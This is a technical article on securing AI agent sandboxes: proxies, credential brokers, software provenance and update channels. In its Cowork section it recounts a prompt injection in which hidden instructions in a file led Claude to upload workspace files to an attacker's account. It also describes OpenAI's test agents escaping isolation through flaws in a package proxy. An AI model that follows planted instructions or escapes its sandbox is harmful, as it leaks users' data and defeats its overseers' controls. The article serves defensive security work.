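Apache Magpie lets `gh` run outside the sandbox because `gh` needs both a secret and a network connection. A filtering proxy can sometimes avoid that exception by reading the requests it relays and adding the secret itself. Users have to trust such a proxy with much more than a proxy that only checks server names.

### One request through the proxy

Suppose the developer's tests need a package from `registry.npmjs.org`, a public registry of JavaScript packages, and her policy allows that server. In a typical sandbox, the download goes like this:

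1. The package manager cannot connect directly, so it asks the proxy for a connection to `registry.npmjs.org`.
2. The proxy compares this name with the allowlist. If the name is missing, Claude Code normally asks the user, who can refuse, allow the connection once or add the server permanently.
3. The proxy looks up the server's address and connects to it.
4. The package manager and the registry set up an encrypted connection through the proxy. The registry presents a certificate, which ties its name to its encryption key, and the package manager checks it.
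5. The package manager requests the package, and the proxy passes encrypted data in both directions.

A proxy can filter only the traffic that reaches it, so a separate component has to block every other route. On Linux, Claude Code does this with a network namespace that has no outside connection. Docker blocks ICMP in its sandboxes. It also blocks UDP, which some web connections use, unless the user turns on an experimental feature and the network policy allows the traffic.

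### Filtering by name and decrypting

Claude Code's built-in proxy allows or blocks a connection at step 2 and by default does not decrypt the traffic that follows. It can therefore filter by the server the program requests, but not by whether the program is downloading a package or uploading the project.

A filtering proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic can't verify that a request is for the site it approved. One provider's servers may host many sites, and the site named inside the encrypted request can differ from the one named to the proxy. Exploiting this difference is called domain fronting. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns about it and suggests that users who need a stronger guarantee use a custom proxy that decrypts traffic.

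A decrypting proxy replaces the encrypted connection between the package manager and the registry with two, one to each. The package manager requires a certificate for `registry.npmjs.org`, so the proxy makes one and signs it with the key of its own certificate authority (CA). Programs in the sandbox accept the certificate only if someone has configured them to trust that CA.

| | Filtering by name | Decrypting |
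|---|---|---|
| Destination | The name the program gives the proxy | That name and the one inside the request |
| Action | Hidden | The exact page or function, and whether the request reads or writes |
| Account | Hidden | Any key or token in the request |
| Contents | Only their size and timing | Everything the program did not encrypt separately |
| Who checks the server's certificate | The program in the sandbox | The proxy |

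The last row shows an advantage of decryption. A malicious program can skip the certificate check, which is why the developer's policy depended on name resolution. If the proxy checks the certificate instead, the connection fails when an approved name resolves to a false address.

In exchange, she has to trust the CA's private key. Anyone who has this key can impersonate any website to a program that trusts the CA, if they can also intercept the program's traffic. The damage depends on where she installed the CA's certificate. devsandbox, a tool that runs commands under bubblewrap or Docker, keeps a certificate for each project and tells common programs inside the sandbox, such as curl and Git, to accept it. If she put the certificate in her laptop's certificate store instead, her browser would probably trust it too. So would Claude Code, which Anthropic says trusts the operating system's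 store by default.

Inspecting traffic also requires a more complicated parser, the code that interprets incoming data. A proxy that filters by name reads only a short connection request, but one that inspects traffic has to interpret whole web requests and responses, which a hostile program or server may have malformed on purpose. The proxy runs outside the sandbox, usually with the developer's rights, so a serious flaw in its parser could expose the developer's whole account. It must also check the real servers' certificates correctly, because the programs behind it no longer can.

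A proxy that decrypts traffic handles passwords, tokens and source code in plain text, and may write some of it to a log. A fault in a proxy that filters by name threatens the promises about project data and outsiders, while a fault in one that decrypts can also break the promise about secrets.

Decryption is worth these drawbacks when a rule depends on something the server's name doesn't reveal, such as the account that receives an upload. It is much less reliable for spotting secrets in outgoing data, because a hostile program can disguise them first. Some programs also accept only one certificate, a practice called pinning, and fail behind a decrypting proxy. The developer can limit the drawbacks by decrypting only the traffic to servers for which it is needed.

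### The Cowork file upload

The developer requires that commands send the project only to approved servers, but her goal is to keep it from strangers, so she must also trust those servers. If an approved server's operator is dishonest, or somebody breaks into the server, the project can leak even though the proxy works. A server working as its operator intended can also pass her files to a stranger if it accepts uploads to any customer's account, including the stranger's.

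Anthropic learned this from a third party's report about Claude Cowork. Cowork's allowlist included `api.anthropic.com`, because the product cannot work without Anthropic's service. The same address serves Anthropic's other customers, and one of its functions stores files in a customer's account.

A malicious file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload other workspace files to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on its allowlist.

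Anthropic says that the sandbox worked perfectly, yet it bases its view that home-made components are the weakest on this proxy failure. The case seems weak evidence for that view, because the proxy correctly applied a rule that was too broad. A proxy from an experienced supplier would have let the files through under the same rule. The promise failed at the first step of the procedure for listing components, which is to check whether the promise holds when everything works as documented.

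Anthropic fixed the problem by adding a decrypting proxy inside the virtual machine for traffic to Anthropic's own service. Each virtual machine receives a session token with limited permissions, and the proxy passes only requests that carry this token. It therefore rejects requests that use an attacker's key, even though their destination is on the allowlist. It also blocks headers (the labelled fields that accompany a web request) that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere.

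Anthropic says the check had to run on the user's side because its servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. That reason does not rule out running the check on the host. A decrypting proxy there could also identify which virtual machine sent a request, and an agent that controlled the guest could not tamper with the proxy.

### What an allowlist entry grants

Anthropic now thinks of an allowlist entry as a grant of every function the user can reach through that domain. For the developer, this means checking what each server can do, as well as who runs it. Her list might include these entries:

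| Entry | Why she needs it | What else it permits | Narrower rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `registry.npmjs.org` | Downloading packages | Publishing packages with any valid token the command has | Downloads only |
| `github.com` | Fetching code | Uploading to any repository the command has a token for | Reading from named repositories |
| `api.anthropic.com` | Running the model | Uploading files to any account the command has a key for | Only requests with the session's own token |
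| `*.googleapis.com` | Google's AI services | Many other Google services, including file storage | The exact server names she needs |

A command can use a token that an attacker supplied, so removing the developer's own tokens from the sandbox doesn't close these routes. Docker warns that its default allowlist contains broad wildcards such as `*.googleapis.com`, and advises users to list the active rules with `sbx policy ls` and remove the ones they don't need. The developer can replace a wildcard with exact domain names in any proxy, but the other three rules work only in a proxy that decrypts traffic.

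A rule that allows only downloads blocks ordinary uploads and makes it harder to send out a large project, but it doesn't stop every leak, because a program can put data in the address it requests.

Permanent approvals require particular care. If a user permanently approves a file-sharing site to get one test working, every later command in the sandbox can also use the site, including its upload page.

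### When an allowed server becomes the way out

Companies often keep a sandbox off the internet but let it use a package proxy, an internal server that downloads packages from public registries and keeps copies. In the cybersecurity test that led to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access but could use such a proxy, JFrog's Artifactory. Artifactory had previously unknown flaws, and according to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, it became the agents' main route to the public internet.

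An allowlist entry for a server can therefore also let sandboxed code do whatever an attacker could do by controlling that server. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) makes this argument and recommends treating any internal service that untrusted code can contact as internet-facing. GitLab also gives more specific advice about the proxy's connections, functions and traffic.

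*Limiting where a package proxy can connect* is probably the most valuable of these measures because it works even against unknown flaws. The proxy needs to contact the registries it serves and very little else, so an intruder who takes it over can reach little beyond those registries. The limit has to be enforced outside the proxy, or the intruder could remove it. OpenAI is adding firewall controls that are independent of its network gateways, and measures to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits.

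*The proxy should expose only the functions that the sandbox uses.* A test run only downloads files, so it doesn't need the proxy's administration pages or the function that exchanges old login tokens for new ones. The proxy should also refuse uploads from the sandbox. Otherwise, agents in separate sandboxes could use it to pass data to each other, much as they could with Docker's shared skills store. OpenAI has stopped giving new research workloads a shared login for its package proxy.

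Monitoring traffic can help catch misuse of a package proxy because normal use is monotonous, with short connections, small downloads and few errors. GitLab suggests alerts for long connections, bulk outbound transfers, repeated requests for nonexistent packages, and any use of the administration functions. Somebody also has to be ready to stop the work when an alert arrives. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after a severe alert from its system that monitors models' reasoning, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

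Patching is necessary but would not have been enough here. JFrog has fixed the flaw that gave the agents internet access, according to Fortune (2026). The release notes for one version of Artifactory credit OpenAI with finding eight flaws (Willison, 2026, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*). Customers could not patch these before anyone had found them.

OpenAI now bars high-risk workloads from "direct or transitive" internet access, where transitive means through another system. It offers a tightly controlled cache for workflows that need material from the internet. If her project's packages rarely change, the developer can take the simpler approach of installing them before the agent starts and then running the tests with no network.

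### The dispute over name lookups in AgentCore

Docker treated name lookups that bypassed its allowlist as a flaw, but Amazon at first defended similar behaviour in one of its products.

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter runs code for AI agents in Firecracker microVMs on Amazon's servers. Amazon originally advertised its "Sandbox" network mode as providing complete isolation with no external access. In September 2025, the security company BeyondTrust told Amazon that code in this mode could still look up public domain names. BeyondTrust considered this a gap in the isolation because a lookup can reach a name server that a stranger runs.

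BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter's 'Sandbox' mode allows DNS queries* (2026) reports that Amazon reproduced the problem and deployed a fix in November, but then withdrew it and decided in December to change the product's description instead. Amazon said publicly that the service was operating as expected and that Sandbox mode allowed name lookups so that code could use Amazon's S3 storage. It said customers who wanted complete isolation should choose VPC mode, in which they configure the network themselves.

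Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, had separately reported the same behaviour in November 2025. Amazon gave Unit 42 the same recommendation and also suggested a firewall for name lookups. BeyondTrust published its findings in March 2026, and The Hacker News reported that Amazon regarded the lookups as intended functionality. In April, BeyondTrust announced that Amazon had closed the route after all.

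BeyondTrust was right about the mode Amazon had advertised, because a lookup that reaches a stranger's server is external access. Amazon's revised description removed the contradiction by weakening the promise, which left customers who had relied on the old wording no safer. Amazon's explanation also seems too weak, because S3's need for lookups of its own names does not explain why code could look up any public name. The April fix suggests Amazon could block the leak without giving up S3.

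The label "Sandbox" doesn't reliably indicate how isolated the mode is. According to AWS's *Resource management*, the mode gives limited external access to AWS services. The compliance check described in AWS's *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check* fails any custom interpreter that uses either Sandbox mode or full internet access, because neither mode counts as private.

The lookups were more dangerous because the sandbox could contain credentials. An interpreter can have a role, which is a set of permissions in the customer's Amazon account, and Unit 42 found that code in the sandbox could read the role's credentials. BeyondTrust reported that the default role in Amazon's starter toolkit could read all of the account's S3 storage and had full access to its stored secrets. According to Unit 42, customers often attached powerful roles because they trusted the isolation. Those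 customers relied on a single network rule to keep the credentials inside the sandbox.

### How a credential broker works

A credential broker keeps secrets out of the sandbox and adds them to approved requests as they leave. For example, Docker's host-side proxy replaces the agent's placeholders with real credentials.

Suppose the agent needs to read a private GitHub repository. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the proxy checks whether the request matches a service it has a credential for, then determines which header to write and what value to put there. It overwrites the header and forwards the request, so GitHub receives a valid token that the command sending the request never had.

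In Docker Sandboxes, the kit chooses the matching rule and the header, and the user supplies the value. A kit with the wrong rule could presumably send her token to the wrong server, so the safety of her secrets also depends on the kit's author. She should check which server a third-party kit names before she stores a token for it. Docker tells users to choose encrypted connections for servers that need these credentials, because anyone on the route could read a token sent unencrypted.

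A broker that adds the token to a request has to decrypt the traffic, because the token belongs inside the encrypted request. Varlock's *Docker Sandboxes* notes that Docker's proxy decrypts traffic to the servers it adds credentials for, and that programs in the sandbox already trust Docker's certificate authority. Varlock sells a competing broker, but what it describes follows from the design. Cloudflare (2026) also introduced credential handling and decryption together for its hosted sandboxes, along with rules on allowed destinations.

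### What a broker protects

In *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes*, Loganathan (2026) says a broker reduces the risk that a secret inside the sandbox will be exposed through prompt injection, logs, files or malicious dependencies. LangChain published the piece and sells the broker it describes, but the reasoning is sound, because a package can't steal a token from an environment variable that contains only a placeholder.

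A broker also limits how long an attack can last. Somebody who copies a developer's GitHub token can use it from any computer until the developer cancels it, perhaps weeks later. With a broker, hostile code can use the token only while it can send requests through the sandbox, and only for requests that match the broker's rules.

Overwriting the header can also keep files from reaching an attacker's account. In the Cowork case, if a broker had replaced the attacker's key with the user's own, the files would have gone to the user's account. This works only if the attacker's key is in the header that the broker overwrites. Anthropic's rule is stricter because it rejects any request that lacks the session's token.

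### What a broker concentrates

The broker puts all these secrets in one program, which also has to interpret requests from hostile code. A flaw in the broker could expose the tokens for every sandbox it serves, whereas without a broker, a flaw in one sandbox might expose only the token stored there. Running the broker on a separate machine keeps the secrets away from an agent that escapes onto the laptop, but doesn't protect them from a flaw in the broker.

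The proxy also has to identify which sandbox sent each request. If a user works on a client's private code in one sandbox and tries out unknown packages in another, the two sandboxes should not have the same permissions. Docker's *Authenticate command-line tools* explains how to store a login for all sandboxes or for one that the user names. Storing it for all of them is convenient, but lets the least trustworthy sandbox use it too.

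A broker can still be a good choice despite these risks. A small program that only handles credentials is easier to review than every package in a test run, and the developer can cancel or replace a token in one place. The case for a broker is weaker if it is part of a large proxy with many other functions, because a flaw in any of them could expose the secrets.

### Misusing a secret without seeing it

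A broker can hide a token from an agent and still let the agent do harm with it. For example, a planted instruction might tell the agent to delete a branch on GitHub or copy private code to a public repository. The agent sends the request, the broker recognizes GitHub and adds the token as designed, and GitHub carries out the request. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of somebody who lacks it.

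Docker's broker lets an agent upload container images to a registry without giving it the registry password. This is useful when the developer wants to publish an image, but a misled agent can also publish one the developer did not want. As with the forwarded SSH agent, commands cannot read the developer's secret, but they can use it in any way the broker's rules allow. Anthropic separately warns about agents that have permissive credentials for an allowed domain.

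A service's reply can also expose credentials. Some services issue a new token to anyone who presents a valid one. If the broker adds the developer's token to a request for a new token, the reply may carry that new token into the sandbox, where hostile code can read it. The broker should refuse such requests, just as a package proxy should block the sandbox from using its token exchange.

The surest way to limit misuse is to give the broker a weaker token. If the agent only has to read one repository, the user can create a token that permits only that and expires soon. GitHub then rejects a request to delete a branch, even if the broker's rules are wrong. Rules in the broker are still useful where a service offers only broad tokens. The broker can allow requests that read data and ask the user before allowing any that change it, though the user then has to judge those requests correctly.

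Some tokens should not be in the broker. For example, a user who publishes a package once a month can do it herself, outside the sandbox, after reviewing the agent's changes, so the broker doesn't need her publishing token.

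## Checking who built a component and from which source

A credential broker with short, clear code protects the developer only if the program on her laptop was built from that code. The same is true of every other component on her list. For each one, she needs to know who publishes it, which source it came from, who ran the build, whether the file she received is the one the build produced, and who has reviewed the code. A label such as "signed" or "verified" usually covers only one of these five points, though people can easily assume it covers them all.

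### Who publishes it

Anthropic publishes its wrapper on the npm registry as `@anthropic-ai/sandbox-runtime`. Only accounts with rights in Anthropic's npm organization can publish under `@anthropic-ai`, but anyone can reuse the name `sandbox-runtime`. DepScope's *@anthropic-ai/sandbox-runtime*, a page of package statistics, lists two packages called `sandbox-runtime` under other people's names, one with a description that begins with the same words as Anthropic's. The company Voratiq publishes another, which changes what the sandbox allows on macOS and adds optional telemetry, according to Pkg Stats' *@voratiq/sandbox-runtime*. PyPI's *Sandbox Runtime (Python)* describes a Python version as mirroring Anthropic's code.

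Nothing suggests that any of these copies is malicious, and Anthropic's licence allows them. But a review of Anthropic's code does not cover them, and Voratiq's version enforces a slightly different policy.

A digital signature is the usual evidence of a publisher's identity. It shows that the holder of a particular private key signed this exact file, so the developer still has to find out whose key it is. npm signs every package in its registry with its own key, which shows that the file came from npm but not who wrote it. Prasakis signed SideKernel himself, and Apple has not notarized it (a process that includes an automated malware scan), so nobody else has confirmed that the key is his.

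The publisher may also be a group. DepScope counted 13 maintainers for Anthropic's package in June 2026, and on npm any maintainer can normally publish a release.

Even a reputable publisher may have stopped maintaining its software. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) reports that coding agents installed MCP servers from a repository that Anthropic's maintainers had archived in May 2025. The security company Glow examined sessions in which agents installed or suggested such servers. In 98% of these sessions, the agent seems to have recalled the server's name from its training data. In one, the agent installed the package after receiving npm's deprecation notice. Developers should therefore choose packages themselves and check whether anyone still maintains them.

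### Which source it came from, and who ran the build

Most package pages link to a source repository. On npm, the publisher writes this link into the package, so the link alone doesn't prove that the package was built from that repository. A provenance attestation is much better evidence. It is a signed statement that gives the file's hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes), the source repository, the exact version of the source, and the service that ran the build.

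How much an attestation is worth depends on who could have forged it. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a specification that grades this. Its build levels are cumulative:

- *Level 1*: a record of the build exists, but the publisher may have written it by hand.
- *Level 2*: a hosted build service generates and signs the record, so the publisher can't simply make one up on a laptop.
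- *Level 3*: the service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the build's own steps, so a malicious build script cannot forge the record either.

GitHub says its attestations reach level 2 on their own, and level 3 if the project also uses a shared, vetted build procedure.

Many projects sign these statements through Sigstore, a free public service. For a package that GitHub builds and npm distributes, the steps are roughly these:

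1. GitHub gives the build job a short-lived token that names the repository and the build procedure.
2. The job creates a temporary key and sends the public half to Sigstore with the token. Sigstore returns a certificate that ties the key to that build job for a few minutes.
3. The job signs the attestation with the temporary key and then discards the key.
4. Sigstore adds the signature to a public log that nobody can quietly edit.
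5. npm checks the attestation and publishes it beside the package.

The publisher has no long-lived signing key to steal, and it can discover signatures it did not request if someone monitors the log.

The developer can check an npm project's packages with the command `npm audit signatures`. The command reports an error for an invalid attestation but not for a missing one, so she also has to look for the attestation on the package's page. PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, began accepting attestations in 2024, but Python's standard installer did not check them at the time.

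An attestation does not show whether the source is any good, and it covers only the build it describes. If that build downloads a ready-made program, or the repository already contains one, the attestation covers how the build packaged the program but not how the program was made.

### Whether the file received matches

The simplest check is to compute the file's hash and compare it with a published one. This catches a damaged or altered download, but if the file and the published hash come from the same website, an intruder could replace both.

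Fixing a version number is weaker still. According to Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026), Lagermann, of the network security company Corelight, configured an MCP server to run one exact release. Over five weeks it ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, and 23 of its 69 packages changed version, including the cryptography library, because the version number applied only to the server's own code. In at least one case the launcher had skipped the project's lock file, which records a hash for every dependency. Corelight then installed five servers once from such lock files and launched them directly. Across 457 starts in two weeks, the installed packages always matched the original list.

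Sandbox-runtime has the same weakness on a smaller scale, since it depends on five packages by DepScope's count. The developer needs a lock file that covers those packages too.

A hash comparison shows only that two copies are equal. To show that a file came from particular source code, somebody has to build it again. A build can be written as *f = B(s, e)*, where *s* is the source, *e* is the environment (the compiler, the libraries and their versions), and *f* is the resulting file. The build is reproducible if anyone who uses the same *s* and *e* gets the same *f*, bit for bit. An outsider can then confirm that the file came from the source without trusting the publisher's build service.

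This works only if the publisher states exactly what *e* was. Docs.rs' *sbexec 0.4.0* describes a small sandbox tool whose developers publish hashes, a list of its components and GitHub attestations, which is more than many larger products offer. Its installer for automated jobs checks both the hash and the attestation. But the project builds with whichever stable version of the Rust compiler is current, so anyone trying to reproduce the file byte for byte must first find out which version was used. The checks also cover only the prebuilt file. A user who installs sbexec through Rust's package manager compiles it on her own machine and gets a file with no attestation.

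A reproducible build doesn't make the source safe. And if everyone who rebuilds a program uses the same tampered compiler, as in Thompson's argument, they will all get the same tampered result.

### The xz backdoor

In March 2024, Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, reported a backdoor in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 of xz, a compression library that most Linux systems include. The official release archives contained a build script that was not in the public repository, and this script activated code hidden in the project's test files. The affected versions had reached development editions of several distributions, though not the main stable ones. The person responsible had contributed to the project for more than two years and become a co-maintainer.

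Most of the evidence described above would have looked fine. The signatures were valid, because a real maintainer had signed the archives. Anyone who rebuilt the library from the official archive would have reproduced the backdoor. Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the script, but projects that use the same build tools as xz routinely add generated files to their archives, so people expected differences and had little reason to read them.

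An attestation that a build service had made the archive directly from the repository would have closed this gap. The co-maintainer could still have put the script in the repository, but other people would have had a chance to see it there. Freund found the backdoor because he investigated why logins on his test machine had become slower. He could trace the problem into the library's code, which is perhaps an argument for open source, but the discovery was lucky and is not a good reason to rely on someone finding the next backdoor.

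### Who has reviewed it

Of these forms of evidence, only an independent audit concerns the quality of the code. A useful audit report states who the reviewers were, who paid them, which exact version they reviewed, what they examined and for how long, and what they found. A developer can learn almost nothing from the word "audited" alone. Sbexec's documentation refers to its "audited 0.4.0 release". Grida's notes mention an "audited release" of Anthropic's wrapper, which may mean only the version that Grida's own developers examined.

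Audits also go out of date. Ecosyste.ms' *@anthropic-ai/sandbox-runtime*, another record of the npm package, lists 45 versions over about six months to April 2026, or roughly one every four days. An auditor who took three weeks would finish about five versions behind. The developer can stay on the audited version or have somebody review the changes since then.

Automated security scores are no substitute for checking who built a component and from which source. In *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, Schipper (2026) cites researchers who tested existing scanners and found that they called 96.89% of MCP servers risky. The researchers judged these warnings unreliable. Schipper's own scanner puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band. He says, against his own interest, that scanners rely mostly on rules of thumb and almost never disclose that nobody has read the source.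 The same doubt applies to DepScope's verdict that sandbox-runtime is "safe to use", with a health score of 89 out of 100.

### Four components of a Linux sandbox

Suppose the developer's laptop runs Debian, a Linux distribution, and she uses Claude Code's sandbox there. Four of the sandbox's components reach her by different routes: bubblewrap, Anthropic's wrapper, the small program that applies the optional seccomp filter, and the kernel. The table lists the evidence available for each in late 2026. "None known" means that no published report is known, though a private review may exist.

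| | bubblewrap | sandbox-runtime | Seccomp helper | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Debian, which signs its package index | Anthropic's npm organization | Anthropic, inside the npm package | Debian, which also signs the kernel for Secure Boot |
| Source | Debian's source package, with its patches | Repository that the publisher links to | C code in the same repository | Debian's source package, with its patches |
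| Builder | Debian's build servers, which publish build records | Known only if the chosen version has an attestation | Build script is public, but who compiled the shipped file is unclear | Debian's build servers |
| Match | Installer checks the hash, and volunteers rebuild Debian packages | Installer checks the hash | Rebuild with the same compiler and libraries | Installer checks the hash, but exact rebuilds are harder |
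| Outside audit | None known | None known, apart from Grida's remark | None known | Many reviewers for parts, none for the whole |

Bubblewrap's provenance is the easiest to check. Debian's installer checks each package against a list of hashes that Debian has signed, and its build servers record which compiler and libraries they used. Volunteers also rebuild packages from the published source and report whether the results match. Because Debian patches the source, a user should read Debian's version and not only the original project's.

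Much of the same evidence is available for the kernel. Secure Boot, a feature of the laptop's firmware, can also refuse to start a kernel without an accepted signature. Exact rebuilds are harder because a kernel build that signs its own modules normally creates a new key each time, so two untampered builds of the same source differ. The developer can establish fairly well that she has Debian's kernel. The main problem is that the kernel is too large for any audit to rule out serious flaws.

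It is still unclear who ran the build for sandbox-runtime, because neither Ecosyste.ms nor DepScope shows whether Anthropic's releases have attestations. The developer should check the npm page for the exact version she uses. `npm audit signatures` has not worked on globally installed packages, so she may have to install the same version in an empty project first.

### The precompiled helper

Even a perfect attestation for the npm package can leave a gap in provenance, as with the seccomp helper, which blocks Unix sockets. Anthropic's package includes the helper prebuilt for two types of processor.

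A contributor from outside Anthropic wanted to add a third build of the helper, for IBM's POWER machines. According to the proposed change (Scottcjn, *seccomp*), Claude Code on such a machine warns that the helper is unavailable and that "unix socket blocking" is disabled, then carries on, which confirms that the sandbox still runs when the filter is missing. The proposal adds a few lines of source code and an 847-kilobyte program that the contributor compiled on an IBM server.

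Anthropic's staff could read the new lines in minutes, but nobody can review the compiled program that way. To check it, they would have to build it themselves, using the compiler version, library version and commands that the contributor provides. Scottcjn may well be honest, but if Anthropic accepted the file as it stood, the next npm release would contain a program built on a stranger's computer. An attestation for that release could still truthfully name Anthropic's repository and a trusted build service, because the program would already have been in the repository when the build began. Anthropic had not accepted the change by May 2026, and by then other people had added unrelated commits to the proposal, including one with details of a payout wallet.

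The same question applies to the two helpers that Anthropic already ships. The developer could compile the source herself and use her own copy. This is probably easier than reproducing Anthropic's file, because the helper includes library code from the machine that built it.

Other sandboxes also reach users as compiled files inside npm packages. Docs.rs' *landstrip 0.16.9* describes one that installs a small JavaScript wrapper and a separate program for each platform. Its author, Sakkinen, argues that a sandbox in a single program avoids an arrangement that is "confusing to audit". He has an interest in saying so, but a single program would leave the developer with fewer suppliers to check. She would still have to learn who compiled it.

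### Does open source make a sandbox more trustworthy?

Anthropic says it published the code of its sandbox runtime "so the boundary is auditable". People can audit the runtime, though this doesn't mean that anyone has done so. The published code did help Scottcjn find out why the filter was missing. But the boundary also depends on Claude Code itself, which publishing the runtime does not open to inspection.

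Prasakis lists 22 sandboxes by isolation and by whether their source is public. Grouped by type of isolation, his results are:

| Isolation | Sandboxes | Marked as open |
|---|---|---|
| Shared kernel | 7 | 7 |
| Separate kernel | 12 | 9 |
| Language runtime, or a mixture | 3 | 3 |

The three closed sandboxes are Docker Sandboxes, Deno's sandbox and Sprites, all of which use microVMs. The total of 19 open sandboxes is slightly high because it includes Daytona, whose developers moved its code to private repositories in June 2026, and SideKernel, which Prasakis says he intends to publish.

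His criterion is also about each product's own code. On a Mac, nono and Agent Safehouse rely on Seatbelt, and SideKernel relies on Apple's virtualization software. Apple doesn't publish the source code for either, so part of the trusted computing base is closed no matter how open the product is. SideKernel also downloads a kernel that the Kata Containers project has already compiled. Prasakis pins that file by its hash, which guarantees that every user gets the file he chose, but not that it matches Kata's source.

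Openness is not evidence that anyone has audited a component. Prasakis recorded openness and isolation but not audits, and he says that SideKernel has had no formal security review. He wrote it with Claude, the model it is meant to confine, which seems a further reason to want a review. Published flaw reports show that people do examine Anthropic's runtime, but the flaw with the empty list of allowed domains was still in public code until version 0.0.16. Published audits may exist for some of the others.

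Public code doesn't show that a product is maintained either. All of VibeBox's public commits date from eleven days in February 2026, and Prasakis could not get a working sandbox from it on two Macs. Docker Sandboxes, which is closed-source, passed 19 of his 23 usability tests, and 12 of the 26 current sandbox users in his informal survey used it. He had planned to compare only open products but dropped that condition to include Docker. The test and survey results reflect Docker's features and popularity, but they don't show that its code is sound.

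With a closed product, the developer can still check Docker's signature, list the files in the package and test how the sandbox behaves. But she has to rely on Docker's statements about the source and the build. Docker could hire auditors to review the code, and a detailed public report from them would be better evidence than a public repository that nobody has read. Docker also has a reputation and paying customers to lose, so it may have more reason to fix flaws than a lone volunteer does.

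On balance, an open-source product is preferable to a closed one when both are maintained and have similar designs. Outsiders can rebuild the program, trace a flaw to the versions that contain it, and check the vendor's description against the code. Open source should count for less than active maintenance, and for much less than an audit of the version in use.

### Provenance of MCP servers

Evidence of who built a component, and from which source, is usually weakest for the tools a developer adds to her agent. OX Security, which sells software security products, analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OX found a source owner for 70% of MCP servers and 93% of npm packages. It also found that 67% of the servers ran on infrastructure controlled by the publisher, so outsiders could not verify the code.

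These percentages don't all describe the same population:

| Figure | What it measures | Population |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Prompt injection or harmful instructions in tool descriptions | MCP servers that OX had flagged |
| 16% | Code that runs on installation or import | MCP servers that OX had flagged |
| 70% against 93% | Source owner found | "MCP servers" and "npm packages", possibly only flagged ones |
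| 67% | Publisher-controlled infrastructure | "MCP servers", possibly only flagged ones |
| 82% | Malicious in the first version OX saw | Almost certainly only malicious servers |

The last figure seems to cover only malicious MCP servers. If it covered all MCP servers, more than four in five would be malicious. OX also uses it to show that there was no clean earlier version to compare with, which matters only for malicious servers. The figures of 70% and 67% come from the same part of the findings and may cover the same group. If so, they are little guide to ordinary servers, because people who publish malicious ones have good reason to hide their identity. None of the percentages is a share of the 542,207 components, which also include Python packages and agent skills.

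An earlier OX report used another sample, 15,465 servers from three public registries. More than 2% of the sample's 5,095 host names no longer led anywhere, and some were for sale, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*. The host name is often the main evidence of who runs a remote server, so a stranger who bought one of these names could pass as the original operator.

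Whether a server is local or remote matters more to the developer than OX's exact percentages. She can read a local server's code, check its hash and pin its version. Anthropic adds that she then knows the code won't change, but Corelight's experience shows that this is true only if she pins the dependencies too. With a remote server, she has no file to check. Anthropic advises treating remote tools from outside its own reviewed directory as untrusted, and trying them first on fake data in an environment where a malicious tool could do little damage.

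## Updates: who can change the sandbox after it is installed

The developer may have good evidence for every component on her laptop, but an update can later replace any of them. If bubblewrap is in the TCB for one of her promises, then anyone who can send her a new version without her review is in that TCB too.

Updates to code that runs only inside the sandbox, such as a library that only the user's tests use, matter much less because her policy already treats commands there as potentially hostile. She can therefore reserve her strictest rules for components outside the sandbox.

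### The channels on one laptop

Suppose her laptop runs Debian and she uses both Claude Code and Docker Sandboxes. The table lists the main ways new code can reach her laptop. It also includes Homebrew, a package manager popular on Macs.

| Channel | Who can push a change | What the laptop checks | Can she pin or refuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian packages, including the kernel, bubblewrap and socat | Debian's developers and security team | A hash in an index that Debian signs | Yes, package by package |
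| A vendor's own apt repository | The vendor | The same, with the vendor's key | Yes |
| npm | Any maintainer of the package or its dependencies | A hash, and npm's signature only if she runs `npm audit signatures` | Yes, with a lock file |
| Homebrew | Homebrew's maintainers and the software's supplier | Usually a hash in Homebrew's recipe | Usually |
| Claude Code's own updater | Anthropic | Whatever the installed version checks | She can turn off automatic updates |
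| Container images | Anyone who can push to the repository | A hash, which stays the same only if she asks for it | Yes, by hash |
| Docker kits | Docker or another publisher | The registry, and a signature if her policy requires one | Partly, since a built-in agent's name follows the tag "latest" |
| Editor extensions | The extension's publisher | Whatever the marketplace and editor check | She can turn off automatic updates |
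| Remote MCP servers | The server's operator | The server's certificate | No, she can only disconnect |

A vendor's apt repository can replace packages unrelated to the vendor's product. Debian's package tool, apt, normally picks the highest version number from all the repositories the user has added, so a repository she added for one product could also supply a bubblewrap package with a higher version number. Package installation scripts also run as root. She can set apt's priorities so that it takes only the named product from that repository.

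The updater can also fail. In April 2025, Docker fixed a flaw that let someone with access to a user's machine gain higher privileges when Docker Desktop, its main desktop program, updated itself. An update from an honest supplier can break a restriction too. Docker Desktop 4.46.0 ignored the configuration of a feature that limits which commands containers can send to Docker, and Docker fixed this in the next version. The developer should therefore repeat her test of forbidden actions after an update, even if she trusts the supplier.

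### Why neither fast nor slow updates are safe

Automatic updates can deliver a fix within hours, but they can deliver a hijacked release just as quickly. IT-Online's *Two-thirds of Docker Hub images contain critical vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the security company Kaspersky scanned 100 random images from Docker Hub, the largest public registry of container images, and found critical flaws in 64. Only about one in ten was fully up to date. Kaspersky also warns that frequent updates greatly increase exposure to attacks on suppliers. The company has a commercial interest because it sells a scanner, and a flaw inside an image matters less if a microVM confines it. Still, the sample shows how far images fall behind when nobody rebuilds them.

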